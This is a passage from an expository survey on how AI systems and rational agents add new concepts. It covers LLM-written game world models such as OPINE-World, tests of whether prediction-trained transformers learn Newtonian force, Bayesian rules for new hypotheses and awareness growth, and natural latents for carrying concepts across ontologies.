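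For the character that moved six times out of ten, the values of q are 7/12 and 5/12, so η is 0.98. Splitting the cases by whether a wall is present gives an η of 0.54 for the open squares and 0.65 for the blocked ones, a weighted average of 0.59. These values are well above zero only because there are so few cases. The system accepts a split if it lowers η by at least 0.05 and produces a group of three or more cases in which one effect occurs at least 95% of the time. The wall split meets both conditions, lowering η by 0.39.

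The table also guides exploration. A plan to reach the goal can't include an effect that the program can't represent, so an agent that only followed its plans might never try the actions that would reveal it. OPINE-World therefore ranks every pair of object type and action by how uncertain its most common effect is. Pairs that it has rarely tried or that have given mixed results rank near the top. After a split, the uncertainty of a group with n identical outcomes is 1/(n + 1), which is 1/7 for the open squares and 1/5 for the blocked ones. As these values fall, the agent turns to other pairs. The system also lists values of a new feature that it has seen but never tested.

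Choosing experiments this way is harmless in games, where a bad experiment only wastes some actions. But a robot that ranked its least understood interactions the same way might give high priority to running the microwave with a spoon inside.

Courtis and colleagues ran the system with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 25 public games, which have 183 levels. The score for each completed level is the ratio of the actions a person needed to the actions the agent needed, squared, up to a cap. An agent that uses twice as many actions as a person earns a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more. Claude on its own scored 1.5%.

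| System | Score | Games completed | Levels completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPINE-World | 78.4% | 20 | 160 |
| OPINE-World without the table of effects | 58.2% | 12 | 126 |
| baseline1 | 63.7% | 14 | 146 |
| DreamTeam | 38.1% | 6 | 98 |
| Continual Harness | 20.5% | 3 | 64 |
| OpenClaw | 5.2% | 0 | 28 |

The strongest competing system, baseline1, also tests programs by replaying the record. The comparison excludes systems that use much stronger language models, such as NVIDIA's NOOA, which scored 85.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

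The most relevant comparison is between the full system and the one without the table. With a limit of 400 actions per game, the full system scored 66.0%, the one without the table scored 53.0%, and a version that replaced the table with occasional random experiments scored 39.5%. Removing the table hurt most in games where the system then never discovered something it needed. In one of them, it kept rearranging pieces it already understood and failed to work out what a button did. The table didn't always help, and in one game the agent spent actions on uncertainties that had nothing to do with the goal.

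Another experiment gave every version the same 757 recorded actions from one game, so differences in exploration couldn't affect the results. The full system's programs predicted 83.9% of 100,000 new transitions exactly, compared with 71.6% without the table. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied a lot. A version without the notes accepted more new distinctions than the full system (2.4 per run against 0.8) but predicted only 66.9% of the transitions, so a distinction can separate past cases without helping to predict new ones.

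OPINE-World relies on the games being deterministic. If chance played a part, mixed outcomes would not show that the model had missed something. *One Life to Learn* (2025) also uses a language model to write the world model as code, but in a more complex game world where chance does play a part. It is also unclear how far OPINE-World's proposals go beyond concepts that its language model, Claude, learned in training. The training data already covered walls, keys, doors and projectiles. The scores show that Claude can pick the right familiar concept from limited evidence, which would be enough for magnetism, but they don't show that it could propose a concept that people don't already have.

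### A system in which people supply the concepts

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenWorld, a framework in which people list the state variables, the actions, the rules in plain language, and some conditions that must always hold. A language model writes only the code for the transitions. The framework accepts the code if it runs on a set of trial cases without breaking the conditions, and a second language model can also review it.

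In three test worlds, the accepted programs reproduced all 24 sequences of 20 steps exactly. A language model that predicted the next state directly at each step completed none of them because its errors accumulated. But when a weak language model wrote the programs, the checks accepted every program, though none was correct in all cases. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that the checks can't show that the declared rules are true.

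People can read everything in such a model because they chose its variables, but the model cannot add a variable they forgot. OPINE-World can add one, but it tests the new program only against what has already happened. Courtis and colleagues say this guarantees nothing about states the agent has never visited.

### Can a network acquire a concept just by learning to predict?

If training on prediction made a neural network form whatever concepts it needed, a separate step for proposing them might be unnecessary. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with planetary orbits. Kepler could predict orbits accurately by describing them as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a force that also applies to other problems. The paper examined whether a network that could predict orbits had also formed the concept of that force.

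A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on ten million simulated solar systems, made predictions that accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. It was then fine-tuned on small sets of examples for new tasks to test how it would generalise. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have treated two situations alike when their masses, relative positions and relative velocities were alike, but it mostly didn't.

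They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For a simpler learner that received the true masses and positions, the search found the correct law every time. The network also failed in a version with only two bodies of similar mass.

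One possible reason is that training on prediction does little to make a network learn distinctions that its predictions don't need. In experiments with the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained to predict moves tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves.

Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates, adding some noise to make the networks more robust. A network given the last 100 positions represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less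 well. One given only the last two represented the force almost perfectly.

This shows that a transformer can acquire something like Newton's concept, but it needed a hint from Liu and colleagues, who gave it only two positions because they knew that Newton's laws require no more. Networks that were given more positions predicted better over long periods, so choosing a network by its predictions would have favoured Kepler's description.

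Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the extra training used by Vafa and colleagues destroyed what it was meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged, and fitted a linear formula to predict the force from its internal activity. On new solar systems, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After extra training similar to Vafa's, the network's own answers had a correlation of 0.05. Every star in the extra training data had the same mass, and the network partly lost its representation of speed and distance.

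The network therefore seems to have contained a lot of information about the force. But Internò and colleagues had to supply the true forces to find it, and their formula was still off by about 25% on average. Vafa and colleagues had asked whether the network would use the concept when it learned something new, and the replies don't show that it would. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method also requires knowing what to look for, so someone who had never heard of force wouldn't have learned about it from any of these networks.

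### New constructions in mathematics

AI systems now invent things in mathematics that people hadn't thought of. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that an internal OpenAI model refuted the conjecture by constructing sets of n points with about n^(1+ε) such pairs, with ε fixed near 10⁻³⁸. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

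The construction surprised experts, and the model had to search a huge space to find it, but it is a definitional extension because mathematicians can define it completely in terms they already had. A proof settles whether it works. The robot can't define "magnetic" in its old terms and can't prove whether the property is real, so it has to judge that from how spoons and pans behave.

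## Giving probability to a hypothesis that was not there before

Suppose the household robot has watched several spoons jump, and a language model proposes magnetism to explain it. The robot's existing explanations, a loose gripper and a faulty camera, already share all of its probability. Magnetism therefore starts at zero, and Bayes' rule keeps it there however well it predicts the jumps. The robot can give magnetism a positive probability only by breaking Bayes' rule or by having kept some probability in reserve. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories.

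### The catch-all hypothesis

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive. The probability of this result is 10⁻¹⁰ if the kitchen is careful and 0.00032 if it is careless, so if she started with equal priors, she is now almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But 0.00032 is still very low, so she thinks of a third possibility, that her test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result. It seems reasonable for her to stop ordering dishes and conclude that this is probably what happened, but standard Bayesianism has no rule that lets her do so.

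In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding a catch-all hypothesis, the statement that none of the hypotheses formulated so far is true. When someone formulates a new hypothesis, it takes its prior from the catch-all, and the old hypotheses keep theirs. Shimony thought the catch-all should have no numerical probability. "Something else" has no content that an agent could weigh against a specific theory, so nobody can work out how likely five positive tests are if the truth is something nobody has thought of.

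Wenmackers and Romeijn turn this into rules for what they call open-minded Bayesianism. In the vocal version, the agent writes symbols where it has no numbers. If τ is the prior of the catch-all and x(E) is the probability it gives the evidence E, the posterior of hypothesis i is

P(hᵢ | E) = P(hᵢ) × P(E | hᵢ) / (Σⱼ P(hⱼ) × P(E | hⱼ) + τ × x(E))

No one can evaluate this, because τ and x(E) are unknown. But the denominator is the same for every hypothesis, so the agent can still calculate the ratio between any two.

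The silent version leaves out the symbols and makes all of the agent's probabilities conditional on the truth being among the hypotheses it has formulated. When the agent adds a new hypothesis, it picks a posterior p for it and multiplies the probabilities of all the others by 1 − p. Suppose the robot gives the loose gripper a probability of 0.9 and the faulty camera 0.1. If it then adds magnetism at 0.2, the others fall to 0.72 and 0.08, and the gripper is still nine times as likely as the camera.

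When a robot reports a 72% chance of a loose gripper, that probability is conditional on one of its three explanations being right. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limit, and even suggest that a humble agent could think of the catch-all's prior as extremely close to one.

### How old evidence can support a new theory

The inspector's five tests support a hypothesis that she formulated only after seeing their results. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayesians have trouble explaining this. Once an agent has updated on some evidence, that evidence has a probability of one, and updating on it again changes nothing. Yet scientists often count long-known facts in favour of a new theory.

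Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend a hybrid of their two versions. The agent stays silent about the catch-all until a new hypothesis appears. It then gives that hypothesis a prior taken from the catch-all and applies Bayes' rule to the whole record, as if the hypothesis had been there from the start. With equal priors, contaminated strips come out 3,125 times as likely as a careless kitchen. Even if the inspector gives contamination a prior of only 1% and splits the rest equally, it comes out about 63 times as likely.

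Another answer, from Daniel Garber, is that the inspector does learn something new, namely that contaminated strips would explain her results. Wenmackers and Romeijn are sympathetic to this view, but it assumes that she can already give the hypothesis a probability.

Under the silent rule, the agent chooses a posterior for the new hypothesis directly, so the old evidence need not have any influence. Going back to choose a prior and updating it on that evidence constrains the agent only if something limits which priors it can choose. Sterkenburg and de Heide note that, unless the new hypothesis contradicts the evidence, the agent can get any posterior it wants by choosing a suitable prior.

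The inspector may also count the evidence twice. She thought of contaminated strips because all five tests were positive, and she may have chosen the prior for that hypothesis with the same result in mind. This risk is greater for a machine that generates thousands of hypotheses and keeps those that fit the evidence.

### Losing the guarantee of convergence

A standard Bayesian agent that gives the true hypothesis any positive probability will eventually predict as well as that hypothesis does. Sterkenburg and de Heide found that open-minded Bayesians, which can add new hypotheses, may lose this guarantee even after someone has formulated the true hypothesis, if there is no limit to how many more will arrive. If there is a limit, they keep the guarantee, because after the last new hypothesis they are standard Bayesians again.

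A simplified version of one of their examples uses a fair coin. The agent follows the silent rule and starts with the fair-coin hypothesis. Before every toss, someone proposes a new hypothesis that fits all the past tosses perfectly and predicts heads from then on, and the agent gives it a posterior of one half. This new hypothesis contributes 0.5 to the probability of heads. The other hypotheses share the remaining half of the posterior, and each predicts heads with a probability of at least one half, so together they contribute at least 0.25. The agent's probability of heads is therefore at least 75% before every toss. After a first toss of heads it is about 92%, because the first proposed hypothesis still fits the data and a second has been added. A toss of tails refutes every hypothesis proposed so far, but another is added before the next toss.

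The agent's expected excess loss is at least 0.144 nats per toss, so the total grows without limit even though the hypothesis space always contained the true hypothesis.

Sterkenburg and de Heide show that a limited supply of prior probability doesn't prevent this if the agent uses the hybrid rule. Suppose that the fair-coin hypothesis has a prior of one half and a newcomer gets one thousandth. The newcomer, designed to match the first 20 tosses, gives them a probability of one, while the fair-coin hypothesis gave them about one in a million. The newcomer is now ahead by about 2,100 to 1. A later newcomer with half that prior needs to match only one more toss to do equally well. Even if the priors shrink forever, newcomers will therefore dominate the agent's predictions again and again, provided that each arrives long enough after the one before.

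The philosopher John Earman worried that later theories would have to take such small priors from the catch-all that they would have no real chance of being accepted. Sterkenburg and de Heide conclude that the greater danger is that new theories keep receiving too much probability.

This can happen even though the true hypothesis never loses its prior, because the bound on a mixture's loss compares the truth with predictions that the whole mixture made from the beginning. The agent gives a new hypothesis full credit for the past tosses, but it made its own predictions of those tosses, and incurred its losses, without that hypothesis.

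The game-playing system OPINE-World also looks for programs that fit the whole record. This is sensible in a deterministic game, where one wrong prediction refutes a program. In a stochastic world, however, a perfect fit to the record is easy to produce and is only weak evidence that the program is correct.

### A repair and its price

Sterkenburg and de Heide propose a forward-looking rule. The agent reserves a fixed amount of prior probability for all future hypotheses and gives each new hypothesis a share of it. The agent also scores each new hypothesis on past data as if that hypothesis had made the agent's own predictions. They borrowed this second idea from online learning theory, where programs combine the advice of experts who don't all give advice in every round.

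A new hypothesis's posterior when it is added then equals its prior, and it can gain on the other hypotheses only by predicting better after that. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that the agent's predictions keep a grain of truth once someone has formulated the true hypothesis. If that hypothesis has a prior of p when it is added, the agent's total expected excess loss from then on is at most ln(1/p), or 4.6 nats for a prior of 1%. In the coin example, a fair-coin hypothesis with a prior of one half limits this loss to 0.69 nats, however many hypotheses are added.

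The drawback is that old evidence no longer supports new theories. Suppose the inspector gives contaminated strips a probability of 1% under this rule. Her five positive tests don't raise that probability, so she has to order more dishes. Each further positive result multiplies the odds of contamination against a careless kitchen by five, so she needs three more before contamination becomes the more likely explanation. Under the hybrid rule with the same prior, she would have been about 98% sure of contamination without ordering any more dishes.

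For the robot, this would mean putting a few more spoons near the knife strip, which does no harm. But suppose it runs the microwave with a spoon inside, sees sparks, and only then forms the hypothesis that metal causes them. Under the forward-looking rule, the sparks it has already seen wouldn't count, and it might need to see several more before it gave the hypothesis much probability. It could instead give the new hypothesis a large prior immediately, but that would leave less probability for later ones. The rule therefore works better for hypotheses that a machine produces in bulk than for a warning that comes after the first accident.

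The bound on the agent's loss also depends on how fast the agent uses up its budget. Suppose the budget is one half, and each newcomer gets half of what is left. If the hundredth newcomer is the true one, the bound is 70 nats. If the k-th newcomer instead gets 1/(k(k + 1)) of the original budget, the total still never exceeds the budget, and the bound is about 10 nats. Earman's worry is therefore still partly justified, but using up the budget more slowly makes it much less serious.

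The theorem covers only the agent's prediction of the next observation. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that its predictions about the distant future converge too, but they haven't proved it, and a robot that plans many steps ahead would need that convergence. Their rule also takes the arrival of new hypotheses as given. In practice an agent would consider new ones mainly when the old ones predict badly, and they leave open how testing for bad predictions would affect the guarantee.

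### Keeping the ratios of old probabilities

Open-minded Bayesianism adds hypotheses about observations that the agent can already describe. Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge that they didn't consider changes in the set of possible observations, which they regard as more radical. Learning about magnetism may require such a change, since the robot had no description for a hanging spoon. Decision theorists study the more general case, called awareness growth, in which an agent starts to consider new possibilities.

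The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed the best-known rule in 2013. In their model, a state of the world specifies what each available action would lead to. Suppose the robot can put a spoon on the counter or on the rack, and the spoon can stay put or fall. There are four states, because each of the two actions has two possible consequences. If the robot discovers a third consequence, that a spoon can fly to the strip, there are nine states, four old and five new. If it discovers a third action instead, there are eight states, because each old state splits into two.

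Karni and Vierø's rule, reverse Bayesianism, requires that the ratios between old probabilities stay the same:

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

Here A and B are any two old states, or sets of old states. Suppose the four old states had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the robot gives the five new ones a total of 0.2. The old probabilities become 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. If an old state splits in two instead, its parts share its original probability. The name comes from the similarity to Bayes' rule, which also preserves ratios, but when possibilities disappear.

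They derive the rule from assumptions about choices. The agent maximises expected utility at each stage. Becoming aware of something new changes neither its preferences among gambles with known odds nor its ranking of bets whose results differ only in old states. Suppose the robot's owner is indifferent between winning £50 in a state with probability 0.4 and winning £100 in a state with probability 0.2. If the owner stays indifferent after the discovery and values money as before, the first state must still be twice as likely as the second.

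The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new states get. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, add an assumption that narrows this down further. The original rule also assumes that a discovery never rules out an old state. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, drop that assumption and preserve probability ratios only among the old states that remain possible.

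### Counterexamples and replies

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, challenges reverse Bayesianism with a coin example. An agent thinks that the tails side of a ten-pence coin always shows a lion, so it treats tails and "a lion faces up" as the same event and gives heads, tails and a lion a probability of one half each. It then becomes aware that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Heads and tails should stay equally likely, so a lion should now be less likely than heads. But reverse Bayesianism also requires the ratio between heads and a lion to stay the same, and both ratios can do so only if Stonehenge gets a probability of zero.

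Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right results. The right results depend on how the agent was already disposed to think about possibilities it was unaware of. In this case, it was disposed to treat Stonehenge as a kind of tails, although it had never thought about Stonehenge.

Steele and Stefánsson object on different grounds. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner was supposed to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend points out that they may be planning a surprise party for you, which you hadn't considered. You now think an affair is less likely than before, relative to the possibility that they are just good friends. Under the principle being criticized, that ratio should not have changed, because both possibilities were old ones. Steele and Stefánsson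 defend a narrower principle which, roughly, preserves the ratio between two old possibilities only if the discovery has no bearing on which of them is true.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that Mahtani's cases treat two steps as one. The agent has to work out how the new possibility fits in with the old ones, for example that Stonehenge is a kind of tails, before a rule such as reverse Bayesianism can assign probabilities. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends orthodox Bayesianism, including the catch-all. He holds that awareness growth always means drawing finer distinctions among possibilities the agent already had, so that Stonehenge was already part of tails.

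The robot's case suggests that the rule works better for complete hypotheses than for individual statements. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that its gripper is loose and gives 1% to a sound gripper without magnetism. It then gives 50% to a new hypothesis, a sound gripper with magnetism. The two old hypotheses fall to 49.5% and 0.5%, so their ratio is still 99 to 1. But the statement "the gripper is sound" is now true under two hypotheses, so its probability rises from 1% to 50.5%. The surprise party seems to work the same way, because it adds a new hypothesis in which your partner and your friend are just friends. An agent that preserved the ratio between "loose" and "sound" would miss the main benefit of learning about magnetism.

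This doesn't settle which hypotheses count as complete, and general arguments don't seem to either. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, takes the usual arguments for updating by Bayes' rule and applies them to awareness growth. The arguments all support the same response to evidence, but they lead to several rules for awareness growth, some too weak and some too strong. Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains the response to a new possibility much less than the response to new evidence.

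### Discoveries that come with evidence

An agent often learns at the same moment that a distinction exists and which side of it is true. In an example from *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021), a patient gives disease A a probability of 1/2 and diseases B and C 1/4 each. The doctor then reports that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that the test results rule out C2. The patient can't apply Bayes' rule directly because they never gave C2 a probability.

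Under Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, the patient first divides the probability of C between its variants, then applies Bayes' rule. If each variant gets 1/8, ruling out C2 leaves a total probability of 7/8, and the new probabilities are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. Disease A is still twice as likely as B because the news ruled out no part of either. The new probability of C1 depends on how the patient divided C, and can be anywhere between zero and 1/4.

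An observer who never sees the middle step can still check whether an agent follows the rule. The ratio between the probabilities of two old events may change only if the news ruled out part of one of them, and the change must lower the relative probability of an event that lost a part. Piermont also proves that if an agent follows the rule through any number of discoveries, its beliefs look as if it started with a single prior over all the distinctions it would ever draw. This holds only if the agent never learns something to which it had to give a probability of zero.

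The rule barely restricts the new probabilities when the news rules out part of every old possibility. Suppose the robot's old states describe only where objects are and whether the gripper is loose. It then learns that some objects are magnetic and that this spoon is one of them. Each old state splits into one part where the spoon is magnetic and one where it isn't, and the news rules out the second part. The robot can divide each state's probability between its parts in any proportion, so the rule allows any new probabilities for the old states as long as those at zero stay at zero. Piermont calls such a discovery a paradigm shift and thinks it appropriate that the rule restricts so little here. But new concepts often split the old states in this way, so an agent that acquires one needs more than consistency with its old beliefs to guide it.

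Becoming aware of a possibility can be informative even if nobody says it is true. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) gives the example of an observer who sees someone act strangely. The observer is fairly sure they understand the situation, so they conclude that the person is irrational. The observer then becomes aware of something new and realises that the person may have had a good reason.

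Their model represents such suspicions with shadow propositions, which are placeholders for things that the agent thinks might exist but can't describe. Only some of the states that the agent considers possible contain shadow propositions. When the agent becomes aware of something new, it discards the states with no placeholder for it, replaces a placeholder with the new proposition in each remaining state, and then rescales the probabilities. If a state has several placeholders, the agent may be unsure which of them the new proposition should replace.

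For example, suppose the robot is 90% sure that its concepts are complete. It thinks there is a 95% chance that its gripper is loose if they are complete, and a 30% chance if something is missing, which gives an overall probability of 88.5%. Once it becomes aware of magnetism, it knows that something was missing, so it lowers the probability to 30% before testing whether any object is magnetic. The odds that the gripper is loose change from nearly 8 to 1 in favour to more than 2 to 1 against, which violates reverse Bayesianism. But Halpern and Piermont's rule doesn't constrain an agent that was certain its concepts were complete, so the robot benefits from the rule only if it had some doubt beforehand.

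It also matters who raises a possibility, and why. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who is unaware of some of the costs a contractor might have. If she is unaware only of high costs, contractors with those costs want to tell her about them, because her offer would otherwise be too low. If she is unaware only of low costs, no contractor tells her. In the first case, she can infer something about the contractor's costs from the disclosure itself, so Francetich and Schipper apply reverse Bayesianism only to the costs that the disclosure hasn't ruled out.

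### Preparing for possibilities one cannot describe

An agent can't give a probability to a particular thing of which it is unaware, but it can give a probability to meeting something new. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies an agent that draws objects one after another and is unaware of each kind until it first appears. If it has drawn n objects of k kinds, the probability that the next is of a new kind is

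(θ + d × k) / (n + θ)

A kind that has appeared m times has a probability of (m − d)/(n + θ). The number θ reflects how much novelty the agent expects initially, and d (0 ≤ d < 1) reflects how much past novelty leads it to expect more. With d = 0, this is the Chinese restaurant process, with θ in place of α. The robot that had seen four cups, two plates and a knife gave something new a probability of 1/8. With d = 0.5 and the same θ of 1, that probability rises to 2.5/8, or about 31%.

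Schipper shows that these probabilities satisfy reverse Bayesianism, because seeing a colander for the first time leaves the ratio between the probabilities of cups and plates unchanged. Schipper also identifies the patterns of choice that reveal such beliefs, so one could work out θ and d from the bets on novelty that an agent accepts.

This is a way to assign a probability to something like the catch-all, which Shimony thought impossible. It could help set the budget in Sterkenburg and de Heide's rule. But it assumes that new things turn up at random from a source that doesn't change. A robot that has catalogued a kitchen for a year has good grounds for estimating how often it will meet a new utensil, but much weaker grounds for estimating how often it will meet a new force, and weaker still if it moves to a laboratory.

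Steele and Stefánsson found few constraints on how an agent should respond to a discovery that takes it by surprise, but Stefánsson argues that there are surprisingly strict constraints on how it may expect to respond to one it anticipates. For example, if the robot were sure that it would soon trust its gripper more, whatever it discovered, it should already trust the gripper more. The robot with shadow propositions meets this standard because its initial 88.5% is the average of 95% and 30%, weighted by the probability it gives to something being missing.

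To plan for unknown consequences, an agent also needs to estimate how good or bad they will be. Karni and Vierø extended their model in 2017 to agents that expect to discover consequences they can't yet describe. Such an agent gives the unknown consequence a utility as well as a probability, and the utility shows whether the agent fears the unknown or looks forward to it. The agent can't work out from its experience what that utility should be. A robot will avoid every unfamiliar object if it sets the utility very low, and will seek such objects out if it sets the utility high.

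The forum post *Open-minded updatelessness* considers AI systems that commit to a strategy, for example before bargaining with another system. The earlier a system commits, the less time it has had to think, and the more likely it is to discover something later that would have changed its mind. It might, for instance, have failed to imagine what the other side would regard as fair. The post proposes, roughly, that the system should then act on the commitment it would have made at the start if it had already had its new concepts. To do that, it has to decide what prior it would have given a hypothesis it had never considered, as the food inspector does under the hybrid rule. Like the inspector, it is free to choose that prior in hindsight, and the other side may doubt a commitment that can change in this way.

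## Which concepts survive a change of ontology

After the household robot has added the concept of magnetism and rewritten its model, its owner will still talk about cups, clean pans and hot food. The new model may describe the kitchen in different terms, and even if its predictions are accurate, the robot may not be able to find the old concepts in the model. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories can agree on everything anyone could observe and still have very different internal structures.

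Suppose an oven is equally likely to be hot or cold and has two sensors, each of which is right 90% of the time. Alice's model has a variable for the oven's actual state, and both readings depend on it. Bob's model has no such variable. In his model, the first sensor is equally likely to show hot or cold, and the second agrees with it 82% of the time. Both models give every pair of readings the same probability, so no readings could favour one model over the other. But nobody could work out the oven's state for certain from Bob's model. The best guess, which is to trust the first reading, would be wrong 10% of the time.

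### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that guarantee a concept in one model can be expressed in terms of another model's concepts. Alice's and Bob's models give the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. An observation can be large, such as everything a camera records in one half of a room. Each model also includes latent variables to explain the observations. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever latent variables he uses.

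A latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given its value:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × P(x₂ | λ)

A latent variable is a mediator between two observations, X₁ and X₂, if it accounts for everything they have in common. It is redundant if each observation alone determines its value. For example, any small patch in a picture of a bicycle may be enough to reveal the bicycle's colour. A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant.

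The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. If two chunks of the gas are some distance apart and each contains a vast number of molecules, we can estimate the temperature very precisely from either one. Once we know the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk give us practically no further information about the other.

The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Once the value of a mediator M is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so seeing X₁ gives no information about X₂. But a redundant variable R is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. If R could still take two different values, seeing X₁ would show which value R had, and this would give information about X₂. So R can have only one value for each value of M.

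If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent variables must mediate between X₁ and X₂, because Wentworth and Lorell require each model to explain fully how the two are connected. His variables therefore determine hers. If both agents use natural latents, each agent's latents determine the other's, so the latents differ only in how their values are labeled.

Conversely, a variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂ is guaranteed a translation only if it is a natural latent. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, as he did with the oven, because X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. He could equally use X₂. To guarantee a translation in both cases, Alice's variable must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is what redundancy means. Since her variable must also mediate, it is a natural latent. The guarantee requires only redundancy from her variable,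 so Bob can still recover a concept that explains just part of the connection between X₁ and X₂ if each observation reveals it.

### How much error the theorem allows

Few variables meet these conditions exactly. The redundancy error is the average uncertainty about the variable, in bits, that remains after seeing only one of the observations. The mediation error is the KL divergence between the actual distribution and the nearest one in which the variable mediates perfectly. The uncertainty about a redundant variable that remains for someone who knows the mediator is then at most

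mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias equally likely. The bias is a perfect mediator, since the flips are independent once we know it. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch will almost always have the same majority unless the bias is close to one half.

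The calculated redundancy error is about 0.058 bits, and a rough check gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips give the bias to within about 0.03. The bias has a 6% chance of being that close to one half, where the majority is nearly a toss-up and carries about one bit. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. A more careful version of the proof halves this bound to 0.058 bits, and the true uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

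With more data, the concept of a hot oven can also survive a change of ontology. If we treat the oven's 22 sensors as two groups of 11, the redundancy error of its state is about 0.0015 bits, down from 0.47 bits with one sensor in each group. Bob can still use the readings of one group as his latent variable, but those readings now almost always reveal the state. The proven error grows with the number of observations, so how we group them also matters. For a die of unknown bias, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500.

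The kitchen robot runs trials with a spoon near the knife strip on Monday and again on Tuesday. Whether the spoon is magnetic is nearly a natural latent over the two days' trials, because either day's trials reveal it by whether the spoon jumps, and once we know it, one day's results hardly help to predict the other's. Any model that predicts both days correctly and explains the connection between them must therefore contain the information that the spoon is magnetic, even if it has no variable with that name.

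However, the theorem guarantees only that a function from Bob's variables to Alice's exists, and that function may be too complicated to find or compute. In the experiments with planetary orbits, Internò and colleagues could read the force from a network's internal activity only because they already knew the true forces. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

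They expect many systems to use natural latents without anyone arranging it. A natural latent contains no more than any other mediator, so a system that can pass on only a little information benefits from keeping it and dropping the rest. It also contains everything that each observation reveals on its own, so a system that has to cope with faulty inputs benefits from tracking it. This seems plausible, but they offer it only as intuition.

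### When the premises fail

The theorem requires the two models to agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂. An agent usually extends its ontology because some of its old predictions were wrong, so its old and new models will disagree about something. But they need to agree only about the observations that anchor a particular concept. The robot's old and new models make the same predictions about china cups, so "cup" can survive the discovery of magnetism. "Loose gripper" has no such guarantee if the robot inferred it only from the jumping spoons, and the robot is better off without that belief.

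A lemma in Wentworth and Lorell's appendix lets us allow for small disagreements too. If the new predictions about X₁ and X₂ have a KL divergence of δ bits from the old ones, we can count this as a mediation error of δ. But a disagreement of 0.001 bits per event adds up to one bit after 1,000 independent events, which is the most a yes-or-no concept can contain. Using fewer events reduces the total disagreement but makes each observation less informative about the concept.

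The agents must also agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. This is easy when the parts are two regions of space or two periods of time, but harder when the division depends on a concept, such as where one object ends and another begins.

A natural latent may also not exist. An exact one exists only if some common fact can be determined with certainty from each observation alone and the observations are independent given that fact. The two-sensor oven has no exact natural latent because its readings are correlated, but every combination of them can occur, so neither reading determines anything about the other with certainty. Everyday concepts may often be like this. A clean shelf makes it more likely that the rest of the kitchen is tidy but doesn't guarantee it, so "tidy" may have no guaranteed translation, which would matter if the owner had stated a goal in that term.

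A chunk of gas doesn't determine the temperature to twenty decimal places, so a temperature stated that precisely isn't redundant. Rounding reduces the redundancy error, but a value rounded too coarsely no longer explains everything the chunks have in common.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use these conditions to check whether their concepts will carry over to theories that nobody has formulated yet. That would work only where the old theory's predictions were right and the new theory explains all the connections between the relevant observations.

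### Condensation

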